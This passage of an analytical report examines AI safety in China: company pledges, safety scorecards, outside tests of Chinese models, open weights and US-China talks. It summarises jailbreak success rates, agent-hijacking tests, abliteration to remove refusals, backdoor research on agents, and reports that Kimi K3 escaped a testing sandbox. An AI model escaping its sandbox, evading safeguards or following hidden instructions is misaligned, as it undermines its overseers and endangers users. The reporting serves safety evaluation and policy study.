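| Tests of frontier models | Carried out by the institutes | Carried out by some members, separately |
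| Resources | In Britain, £50 million a year and more than 100 staff | No known separate staff or budget |

Canada, France and India had also chosen networks. The Chinese association included catastrophic risk among its subjects from the start, whereas France and India announced theirs without mentioning systems that might be hard to control.

The English version of its launch document is a little stronger than the Chinese. The English calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds, which would have given governments a fixed point at which to act. The name also puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

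Fu Ying, who presented the association in Paris, wrote an article in the South China Morning Post defending open-source models, which many Chinese companies publish. Bengio had warned that releasing ever more powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu accepted that open models were easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helped people find problems. Her argument doesn't address TC260's point in 2026 that developers can't repair every copy of an open model.

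Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference in July 2025 to show how much domestic influence the association had. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The session gave the association's members a larger audience. The conference's action plan contained detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how they would be carried out.

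The members' own tests range from whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals to whether its answers harm China's national image. CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety and security shows that much of this work deals with ordinary problems. In the first half of the report, which Jeffrey Ding translated for ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the only results from CAICT's safety benchmark concern hallucinations. All fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10 percent.

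### Counting Chinese safety research

Concordia AI tried to measure technical work by counting papers on frontier AI safety, from April 2023 to May 2024, to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. The average rose from 6 a month in the first seven months to nearly 15 a month in the next six, for a total of roughly 130 papers.

The largest group was on alignment, meaning methods for making models act as people intend. Chinese researchers tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, studied whether a model's values stay the same across languages, and looked for ways a weaker system could correct a stronger one. Others attacked models to find their weaknesses. A team from Peking University and WeChat, for example, planted backdoors in AI agents and corrupted agents that shop on the web.

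Some researchers wrote tests for the dangers that worry Yao and Zeng. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. A Tianjin University group tested models for "self-awareness" and "power-seeking". The Shanghai laboratory also built a benchmark that includes Chinese values such as harmony. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, was much rarer.

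Concordia AI identified the main research groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually direct the work. A group qualified if one of its researchers was listed in one of those places on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with thirteen on an October 2023 list with looser criteria. Most were at universities, and nearly all were in Beijing and Shanghai.

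| Type | Examples of groups |
|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Companies | ByteDance's responsible AI team, Microsoft Research Asia |

The company entries show how hard it is to define Chinese research. Researchers based in the United States did ByteDance's work, and Microsoft is an American company. Sheehan noted in 2024 that leading Chinese developers had published little safety research compared with American ones. Companies may also do safety research they don't publish, which the counts would miss.

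They also leave out a lot of relevant work. Concordia AI included only papers on large models and AI for scientific research, and says this excluded many safety papers on smaller models. Much interpretability research uses small models because they are easier to take apart, so the method makes that field look weaker than it is. The count can also make a field look stronger than it is, because it gives a minor variation on a known technique the same weight as an important discovery. Concordia AI tried to judge quality by the groups' past prizes and citations, and found that eight of the eleven had a researcher with a major honour, but these honours reflect the researchers' earlier careers more than their safety work.

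The rise may also partly reflect the boom in research on large models that followed ChatGPT. Without the total number of Chinese AI papers for the same months, it is impossible to tell whether safety's share grew. Concordia AI also has an interest in the field's growth, because it trains safety researchers in China and has received consulting fees from companies there, though it says none of this money was related to the report.

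The topics have moved closer to loss of control since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers papers that Chinese researchers published in early 2025 on superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. By the end of that year, some were measuring the risk that agents copy themselves, according to Concordia AI. More research doesn't necessarily make models safer. Concordia AI's tests in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, but its headline described loss-of-control safety as stagnating.

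### What surveys find

The warnings come from a small group of prominent people, and signatures on open letters can't show how common their views are among Chinese researchers. Polls could, but Concordia AI found in 2024 that none had a fully representative sample and that those on frontier AI were not representative at all. The only relevant new poll in the preceding six months was a survey of the public by the state-backed news site The Paper in March 2024. In that poll, 63 percent of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control.

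More than two-thirds of those respondents were under 35. The poll didn't define "loss of control", which could mean anything from an extinction threat to a faulty self-driving car. It also didn't ask people to weigh the dangers against the benefits. Concordia AI's cautious reading of all the polls was that the Chinese public seemed to think AI could cause human extinction, but that people could control the risk and the benefits outweighed it.

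In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran a much better survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, including 2,036 in China. They first asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. China had the highest average, 5.59, compared with 5.54 in Britain, 5.40 in the United States and 5.28 overall.

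Respondents then compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from government or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

| Choice | All seven countries | China |
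|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Safety, by 12 percentage points | Slight lean to safety, not statistically significant (p = 0.072) |
| Government or technology firms | Government | Government, with the largest effect of any country |
| National or international rules | International | National |

The Chinese result on safety falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but crosses it when the researchers leave out the weights that adjust the sample to the population, so it does not clearly show "no preference". The safest conclusion is that Chinese respondents preferred safety by a small margin, while British and German respondents preferred it by a much larger one.

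Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that China's approach to AI fits public opinion on government authority but departs from it on the level at which AI is regulated and, to some extent, on the aim. They base this on the combined preferences of respondents in all seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which are mostly what their government has written. They were less keen on international regulation than Yao, Xue and Zeng are, but the survey covered AI in workplaces, police forces and armies and did not mention an AI that escapes control.

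The high Chinese score on the need for regulation also calls for some caution, because national habits in answering rating scales may have raised it. The researchers attribute to these habits the fact that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. They therefore rely mainly on questions that made respondents choose between two proposals, which removes the problem.

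The sample came from an online panel, and the Chinese respondents were well educated and fairly prosperous, with 46 percent in the highest education group and only 11 percent in the lowest income group. The weights corrected for age, gender and education but not for income. Across the seven countries, support for regulation rose with income, so a panel with too few poor people may overstate that support. It may also understate the Chinese preference for safety, because respondents with high incomes, good education and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation.

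Inattention was a problem in all seven countries. The researchers hid an instruction in one question, and 31 percent of Chinese respondents failed to follow it, the second-lowest failure rate. Leaving out the people who failed made little difference to the findings.

Political pressure is a more serious problem in China. Agreeing that AI needs regulation means agreeing with existing government policy, and people may be reluctant to tell a survey company that they trust firms more than the state. The paired proposals reduce this pressure a little, because each one mixes several features and no single choice reveals a political opinion, but the results still can't distinguish real confidence in government from caution. Respondents have also had little chance to hear the opposing case, because Chinese media publish warnings about AI but leave little room for public criticism of how the state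 uses it.

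## What Chinese AI companies do about safety

Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI, signed the scientists' statement on red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge by AI developers. Zhipu has since renamed itself Z.ai, and as of June 2026 it had still not published a safety framework. Other Chinese developers have also signed safety pledges but published little about how they keep them. Outside testers have found that these developers' models are good at hacking and poorly protected against misuse.

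### Three sets of promises

The British and South Korean governments obtained the Seoul commitments from 16 companies. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories agreed to keep assessing their models' risks, set thresholds for acceptable risk, and not develop or deploy a system if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) cautions that those companies may have stayed away for reasons other than lack of interest.

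In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads in practice, published a domestic pledge called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Its 17 first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot. Some writers count 16 companies because Zhipu had already signed in Seoul.

In July 2025 CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, issued a revised version of the commitments, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

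| | Seoul, May 2024 | Industry alliance, December 2024 | CnAISDA, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds, and no deployment if risks stay too high | "Realistic" risk baselines that each company sets | Same as 2024 |
| Testing | Continuous risk assessment | Expert attacks on a model before each release or update | Same as 2024 |
| What to publish | A safety framework | Safety measures, and the model's abilities, limits and risks | Same as 2024 |
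| Frontier dangers | Severe threats from the most capable models | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Misuse of AI in high-risk settings |
| International cooperation | Part of an international summit | No separate commitment | New seventh commitment |

The main difference is that Seoul signatories must decide in advance what would make them hold back a model, while Chinese signatories promise only to set baselines and manage risks. Singer suggests that officials may have seen red lines as too restrictive when they wanted to show that they welcomed AI. The Chinese pledges go further on other subjects, with detailed promises to protect data and infrastructure, and a line on safety measures for open-source releases.

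CAICT presented the prevention of frontier risks as new in the 2025 version of the companies' commitments. The coverage of misuse was new, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) interprets the wording as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. But the drafters also removed the 2024 promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest the companies had come to mentioning loss of control.

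None of the three pledges carries a penalty. CAICT said in 2025 that it would follow up with the Chinese pledge's signatories through disclosure and testing, which gives that pledge some supervision. The alliance's earlier work contributed to binding rules, so companies have some reason to take the pledge seriously.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) concluded that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. It noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second Chinese round. A reader objected in a comment under the article that the second text was only a plan for future work, which companies hadn't yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had published accounts of how they carried out the first pledge. Zhang and colleagues found that five new companies did sign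 the second text, which is hard to reconcile with the first part of the objection. The reader's point about the published accounts is fair, but the companies wrote those accounts about themselves.

### Frameworks, risk tests and a scorecard

A safety framework, or frontier safety policy, is a company's plan for handling dangerous abilities in its AI models. The company names the abilities it worries about, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them. It also sets thresholds and decides in advance what it will do if a model crosses one, such as adding safeguards or delaying release.

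The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no such framework. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi, then graded the companies. A is normally the top grade, and F is a fail. The table includes Anthropic, which came first.

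| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |
| Overall score (0 to 4.3) | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The companies got failing grades for risk assessment because of what they left out of their model reports. The institute looked for tests on weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deception by the model, and manipulation of people. DeepSeek's report on V4 and Alibaba's on Qwen 3.5 Max covered none of these. Z.ai's report on GLM-5 included a score of 43.2 percent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, but presented it as evidence of the model's skill and didn't discuss the risk.

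The reviewers praised Z.ai for being more open than the other two and the only Chinese company to answer the institute's questionnaire. They also praised Alibaba for doing better than expected on safety benchmarks and for being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave.

Z.ai and Alibaba got a little credit under safety frameworks for having safety teams. All three companies got some for signing pledges, but one reviewer dismissed the pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

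A company can score low because it does little about safety or because it publishes little about what it does, and the institute acknowledges that it can't always tell which. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, two of the dangers in the scientists' red lines, but it hasn't published the results. If the report is right, DeepSeek knows more about its models' dangers than its F for risk assessment suggests, but outsiders can't check how well it ran the tests or whether the results affected any release.

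Some Western companies did badly too. The French company Mistral, another Seoul signatory, also had no framework and scored 0.33, the lowest of all. Elon Musk's xAI had a framework but still failed overall. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The gap between the best American companies and the three Chinese ones remains wide, especially in testing for dangerous abilities.

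The index leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Colville reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance was expanding its AI safety testing.

The most complete Chinese framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It sets two kinds of threshold, yellow lines and red lines. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework names the benchmarks developers should use to test for this. It also sets thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control.

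The laboratory applied the method to Chinese and foreign models, using software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and published the results. Elmgren and colleagues regard this as a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on deception or weapons. The framework was meant as a model for other developers, but eleven months later none of the three companies in the index had published one of its own.

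### What outside testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the most detailed public test of a Chinese model in 2026, on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released as an open-weight model in June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

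The model's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI sent, such as requests for help planning an attack. Well-known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks in building working attacks on a browser component, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

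GLM-5.2 did well in tests of resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked on it, but CAISI's automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models. Z.ai itself had published no results on cyber abilities, agent security or safeguards.

CAISI works for a government that competes with China in AI, so its findings should be read with caution. However, the evaluators checked their set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's own benchmark results, and they reported the model's strengths. A bigger limitation is that they ran the model on their own servers, so the results show what someone can do with a downloaded copy. Users of Z.ai's website or API may encounter additional filters, and Chinese rules require content controls on public services in China.

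Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month later. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI asked it to attack a simulated company network in a 32-step test that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

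Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once given a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The same model escaped the British institute's sandbox in August.

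Other researchers have tested whether jailbreaks can make Chinese models give harmful answers. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (February 2026), jailbreak success rates in the basic safety category varied widely.

| Model | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.3% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

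The two DeepSeek models are versions of the same release, yet one was nearly five times as easy to jailbreak as the other. A company's record on one model is therefore a poor guide to its next one, and general statements about the safety of "Chinese models" hide these differences. Western models are also vulnerable to jailbreaking. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that all seven systems it covered, including ones from Alibaba and ByteDance, were weak when testers actively tried to break them.

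Chinese bodies also test domestic models. Zhang and colleagues describe a CAICT study of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which rated two of them high risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. CAICT's testing is closer to the British and American tests than the question banks that companies use for filing are.

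### Why open weights make safeguards harder

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things for copies that people have downloaded.

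The remaining protection is mostly the model's training to refuse harmful requests. As TC260 also warned, users can often remove it, for example by abliteration, which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing. CAISI therefore treated its results on GLM-5.2 as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse it. The British testers didn't need such methods with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again.

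Open models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones, which has given defenders time to prepare. According to AISI, that time is shrinking. In 2025 open models trailed the best closed models in hacking by six to ten months, but GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by four to seven. AISI also estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with an Anthropic model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

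Chinese developers argue that open weights also help defenders. Moonshot says they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, without sending private code to an outside company. The best example is Hugging Face's response to an intrusion in July 2026. According to The Standard, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

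The example supports the developers, but GLM-5.2 was useful because it worked with attack code, the same behaviour CAISI had recorded as a gap in the model's safeguards. Investigators and attackers often make the same requests, and a developer that has published the weights can't check who is making them.

For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. It kept general programming material. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these measures.

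This protection suits open weights because every copy of the model carries it. Users can remove a model's refusals to reach knowledge it already has, but restoring missing knowledge takes new data and more training. The effect was modest, though. The filtered model still passed about four-fifths of the test and beat its predecessor, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill.

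Moonshot also stated a policy that comes closer to a red line than any other recent Chinese company statement. It aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit rises as competitors improve, so when a closed American model becomes better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model without breaking its policy.

Moonshot announced the measures about a week after the Ministry of Commerce and MOST proposed to ban exports of AI that is good at writing malicious code. The proposal probably didn't cause the filtering, since Moonshot had to choose its training data before it trained the model. The company may have known that rules were coming, or reacted to that summer's tests of Kimi K3. Either way, a developer that wants to keep publishing weights now has a commercial reason to limit its models' hacking skills.

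### Why companies publish so little

The simplest explanation for Chinese companies' limited work on frontier risks is that nobody requires it. In notes for its reviewers, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers these risks. A draft Shanghai standard mentions biological weapons, deception and self-copying, but its testing section covers only cyberattacks. A company that breaks existing laws on data and online services, however, can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its turnover. Companies therefore put their effort into the content tests they must pass before a public launch.

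The institute also says that Chinese companies watch for signals from officials and often follow draft rules before they take effect, so they have less need to make their own promises. The reviewers were unimpressed by this defence and called waiting for government guidance "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI.

Several American companies expanded their frameworks as deadlines under state and European laws approached, which supports the legal explanation. Mistral is a counterexample, since it works under European rules and still had no framework. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frameworks and tests for catastrophic risk. They argue that this would fit the existing system for handling emergencies, because a national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

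Lack of money and staff may explain part of the difference for start-ups. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, tiny for a company that trains frontier models, and researchers and chips used for safety tests can't be used to build the next model. But Alibaba, one of China's richest technology companies, scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai. Z.ai is also less constrained now, because its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. A company of that size could afford to publish a few tests of dangerous abilities, so its priorities must matter as well.

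Executives also have reasons to leave public debate on AI policy to scholars. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 showed how much a technology company can lose when it is in conflict with the government. A Chinese executive who warned about extinction might seem to criticise a national programme to put AI into every industry, whereas an American executive who does so may attract customers or influence a law.

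Chinese AI companies can raise concerns with officials in private. According to Singer, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, in early 2025 to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. Such conversations may cover safety, but outsiders have no record of them to compare with the company's promises.

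## What China does in international talks on AI

A government that joins international talks has to choose whom to send, what to sign and what to tell the public afterwards, and these choices are evidence of what it wants. Companies, by contrast, can keep their safety tests private.

China's choices may reflect worry about the risks of AI, fear that other countries will write the rules without it, or competition with the United States for influence among developing countries. A government worried about risk would accept limits on its own conduct and want to talk to the United States even in private. One afraid of exclusion would care about being invited to talks and having a seat in them, and one courting developing countries would prefer to work through the United Nations and would offer technology and training. Most of China's moves fit more than one of these motives.

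### The Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the initiative, China asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and calls for tests matched to a system's level of risk. China also seeks a stronger voice for developing countries, supports UN discussion of an international body to govern AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers.

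The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Chinese officials must have drafted the Initiative earlier, but the original controls had been in force for a year. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, China had been arguing for equal participation in AI governance since around 2019, and Chinese scholars complained that the West was not a willing partner and suggested turning to developing countries instead. China's interest in those countries therefore comes partly from its fear of isolation. The clause on human control shows that the drafters also had safety in mind, but they wrote it as a duty for developers everywhere and gave no government a way to check compliance.

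Two weeks later Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders believed they had received a last-minute invitation. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and former AI scientist, and signed the declaration alongside the United States. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the declaration recognised AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control.

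The Bletchley summit did little for China's standing among developing countries, so worry about AI risk and fear of exclusion better explain why China signed the declaration. These two motives are hard to separate, because the declaration imposed no duties and refusing to sign would have left China outside the group. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. A government driven mainly by fear of catastrophe would have had good reason to join, although China could have had other reasons for not joining this one statement.

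### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

A week before the Seoul summit, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. The Chinese delegation included officials from the Foreign Ministry, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. As far as Sheehan knows, the Americans came only from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

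The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which manages relations with the United States, led the Chinese side, but the arms control department now coordinates the ministry's work on AI. In their public accounts of the talks, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. The talks probably stalled because each government wanted to discuss the other's conduct, and the American election then made any long-term arrangement uncertain.

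The range of Chinese ministries represented suggests that Beijing took the meeting seriously. The complaint about restrictions suggests that Beijing also wanted access to technology, a goal that none of the three motives fully covers.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording. It was the first time China had said this, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024), an American radio report.

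This step is the clearest sign that China worries about risk, because it won China no seat in a rule-making body and offered nothing to developing countries. But it required little of either side, since neither had to change anything that outsiders could inspect, and the statement did not limit the size of China's arsenal. The United States had pressed China for months to discuss nuclear arms, and China may have preferred a short sentence about AI to negotiations over its warheads. At the same meeting Xi criticised the American export controls, as the Chinese delegation had in Geneva.

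China also co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN that year, and in July the General Assembly adopted China's own resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. The Chinese resolution dealt mainly with access to the technology, so it is much better evidence that China was competing for influence than that it was worried about dangerous models.

### Paris, the Action Plan and a new organisation

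China received an early leader-level invitation to the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Sheehan, and sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and Politburo member. It signed the final declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

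The Paris AI summit gave less attention to extreme risks than the Bletchley summit had, yet China sent a much more senior official. The invitation and the chance to appear more cooperative than Washington explain this better than fear of losing control of AI. Fear of exclusion was also part of the reason for creating CnAISDA, which China presented in Paris.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in the city. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan for American dominance in AI that included exporting American systems to friendly countries.

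Most of the 13 points in China's Action Plan are about spreading AI, through computing infrastructure, shared data, open-source software, common standards and training for developing countries. The point on safety calls for assessing risks, grading AI systems, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. These measures resemble those in China's domestic plans, and the Action Plan doesn't require countries to adopt them.

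Competition for influence best explains both the plan and the organisation. Li presented the organisation as a way to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. Basing it in Shanghai also reduces China's risk of being excluded, since other countries can't easily keep China out of a body it hosts. The organisation does much less to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a body for sharing AI with developing countries has little power over the American laboratories that build the most capable models.

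### The dialogue of May 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After their May meeting in Beijing, the two governments gave different descriptions of their agreement to hold talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Five days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue but did not name any danger. He said the two "leading AI powers" should promote development and improve governance for the good of the whole world, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

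Guo's words are consistent with a wish for recognition. After years of complaining about exclusive clubs, China had a dialogue with only one other member, in which it counted as an equal. But officials also had a new risk to discuss, because Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public on the grounds that hackers could exploit it. China's companies and power grids could be targets.

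### September and the channel for incidents

The United States suggested the incident channel. According to Sedensky (2026, *Bessent*), Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". The next day Bessent said he wanted both sides to agree on the main dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" and non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

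The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said on 24 September that China and the United States had held the first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", which also dealt with tariffs (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Economic officials led the Chinese side, whereas diplomats had led it in Geneva.

In talks with Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and should together prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)). Before the summit, however, Trump had written that he wished to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

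The US and Chinese governments published almost identical statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side. They agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said the leaders had agreed on the term, while the Chinese statement used "AI".

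China accepted the channel within a week of the American proposal, even though it excluded the UN and developing countries. That makes worry about risk a better explanation than competition for influence, particularly since AI agents had broken into real systems that summer. But China didn't have to give anything up. In the middle of the month, Chinese state media had also attacked American calls for a slowdown, so a cooperative summit repaired some of the damage to China's image.

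Neither government has published rules for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

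Triolo points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to warn each other. TC260's 2025 emergency guide gives China part of such a system, but it does not clearly require companies to report an agent that escaped during an internal test. A binding Chinese rule for such cases would be much stronger evidence of concern than China's agreement to the channel.

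### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, after trade, drugs and fraud and before Taiwan. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel.

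The American account went further. Trump said the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate regulation for safety, but he also said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

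Xi's general phrase about human control could cover military decisions, and Bessent may have taken it that way. China may also have agreed in private but not wanted to publish a limit on its armed forces. The evidence for a Chinese commitment is much weaker than in 2024, when both governments put the nuclear understanding in writing.

China and the United States kept competing during the talks. China had proposed its export controls on AI in October. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

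Earlier that month Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Writing in Caixin after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Talks on this subject would reveal more about China's priorities than another statement on human control.

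### Where Chinese and American documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for promising subjects for such talks by comparing documents written for domestic readers in China and the United States. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, corporate white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations, which governments write partly for foreign readers.

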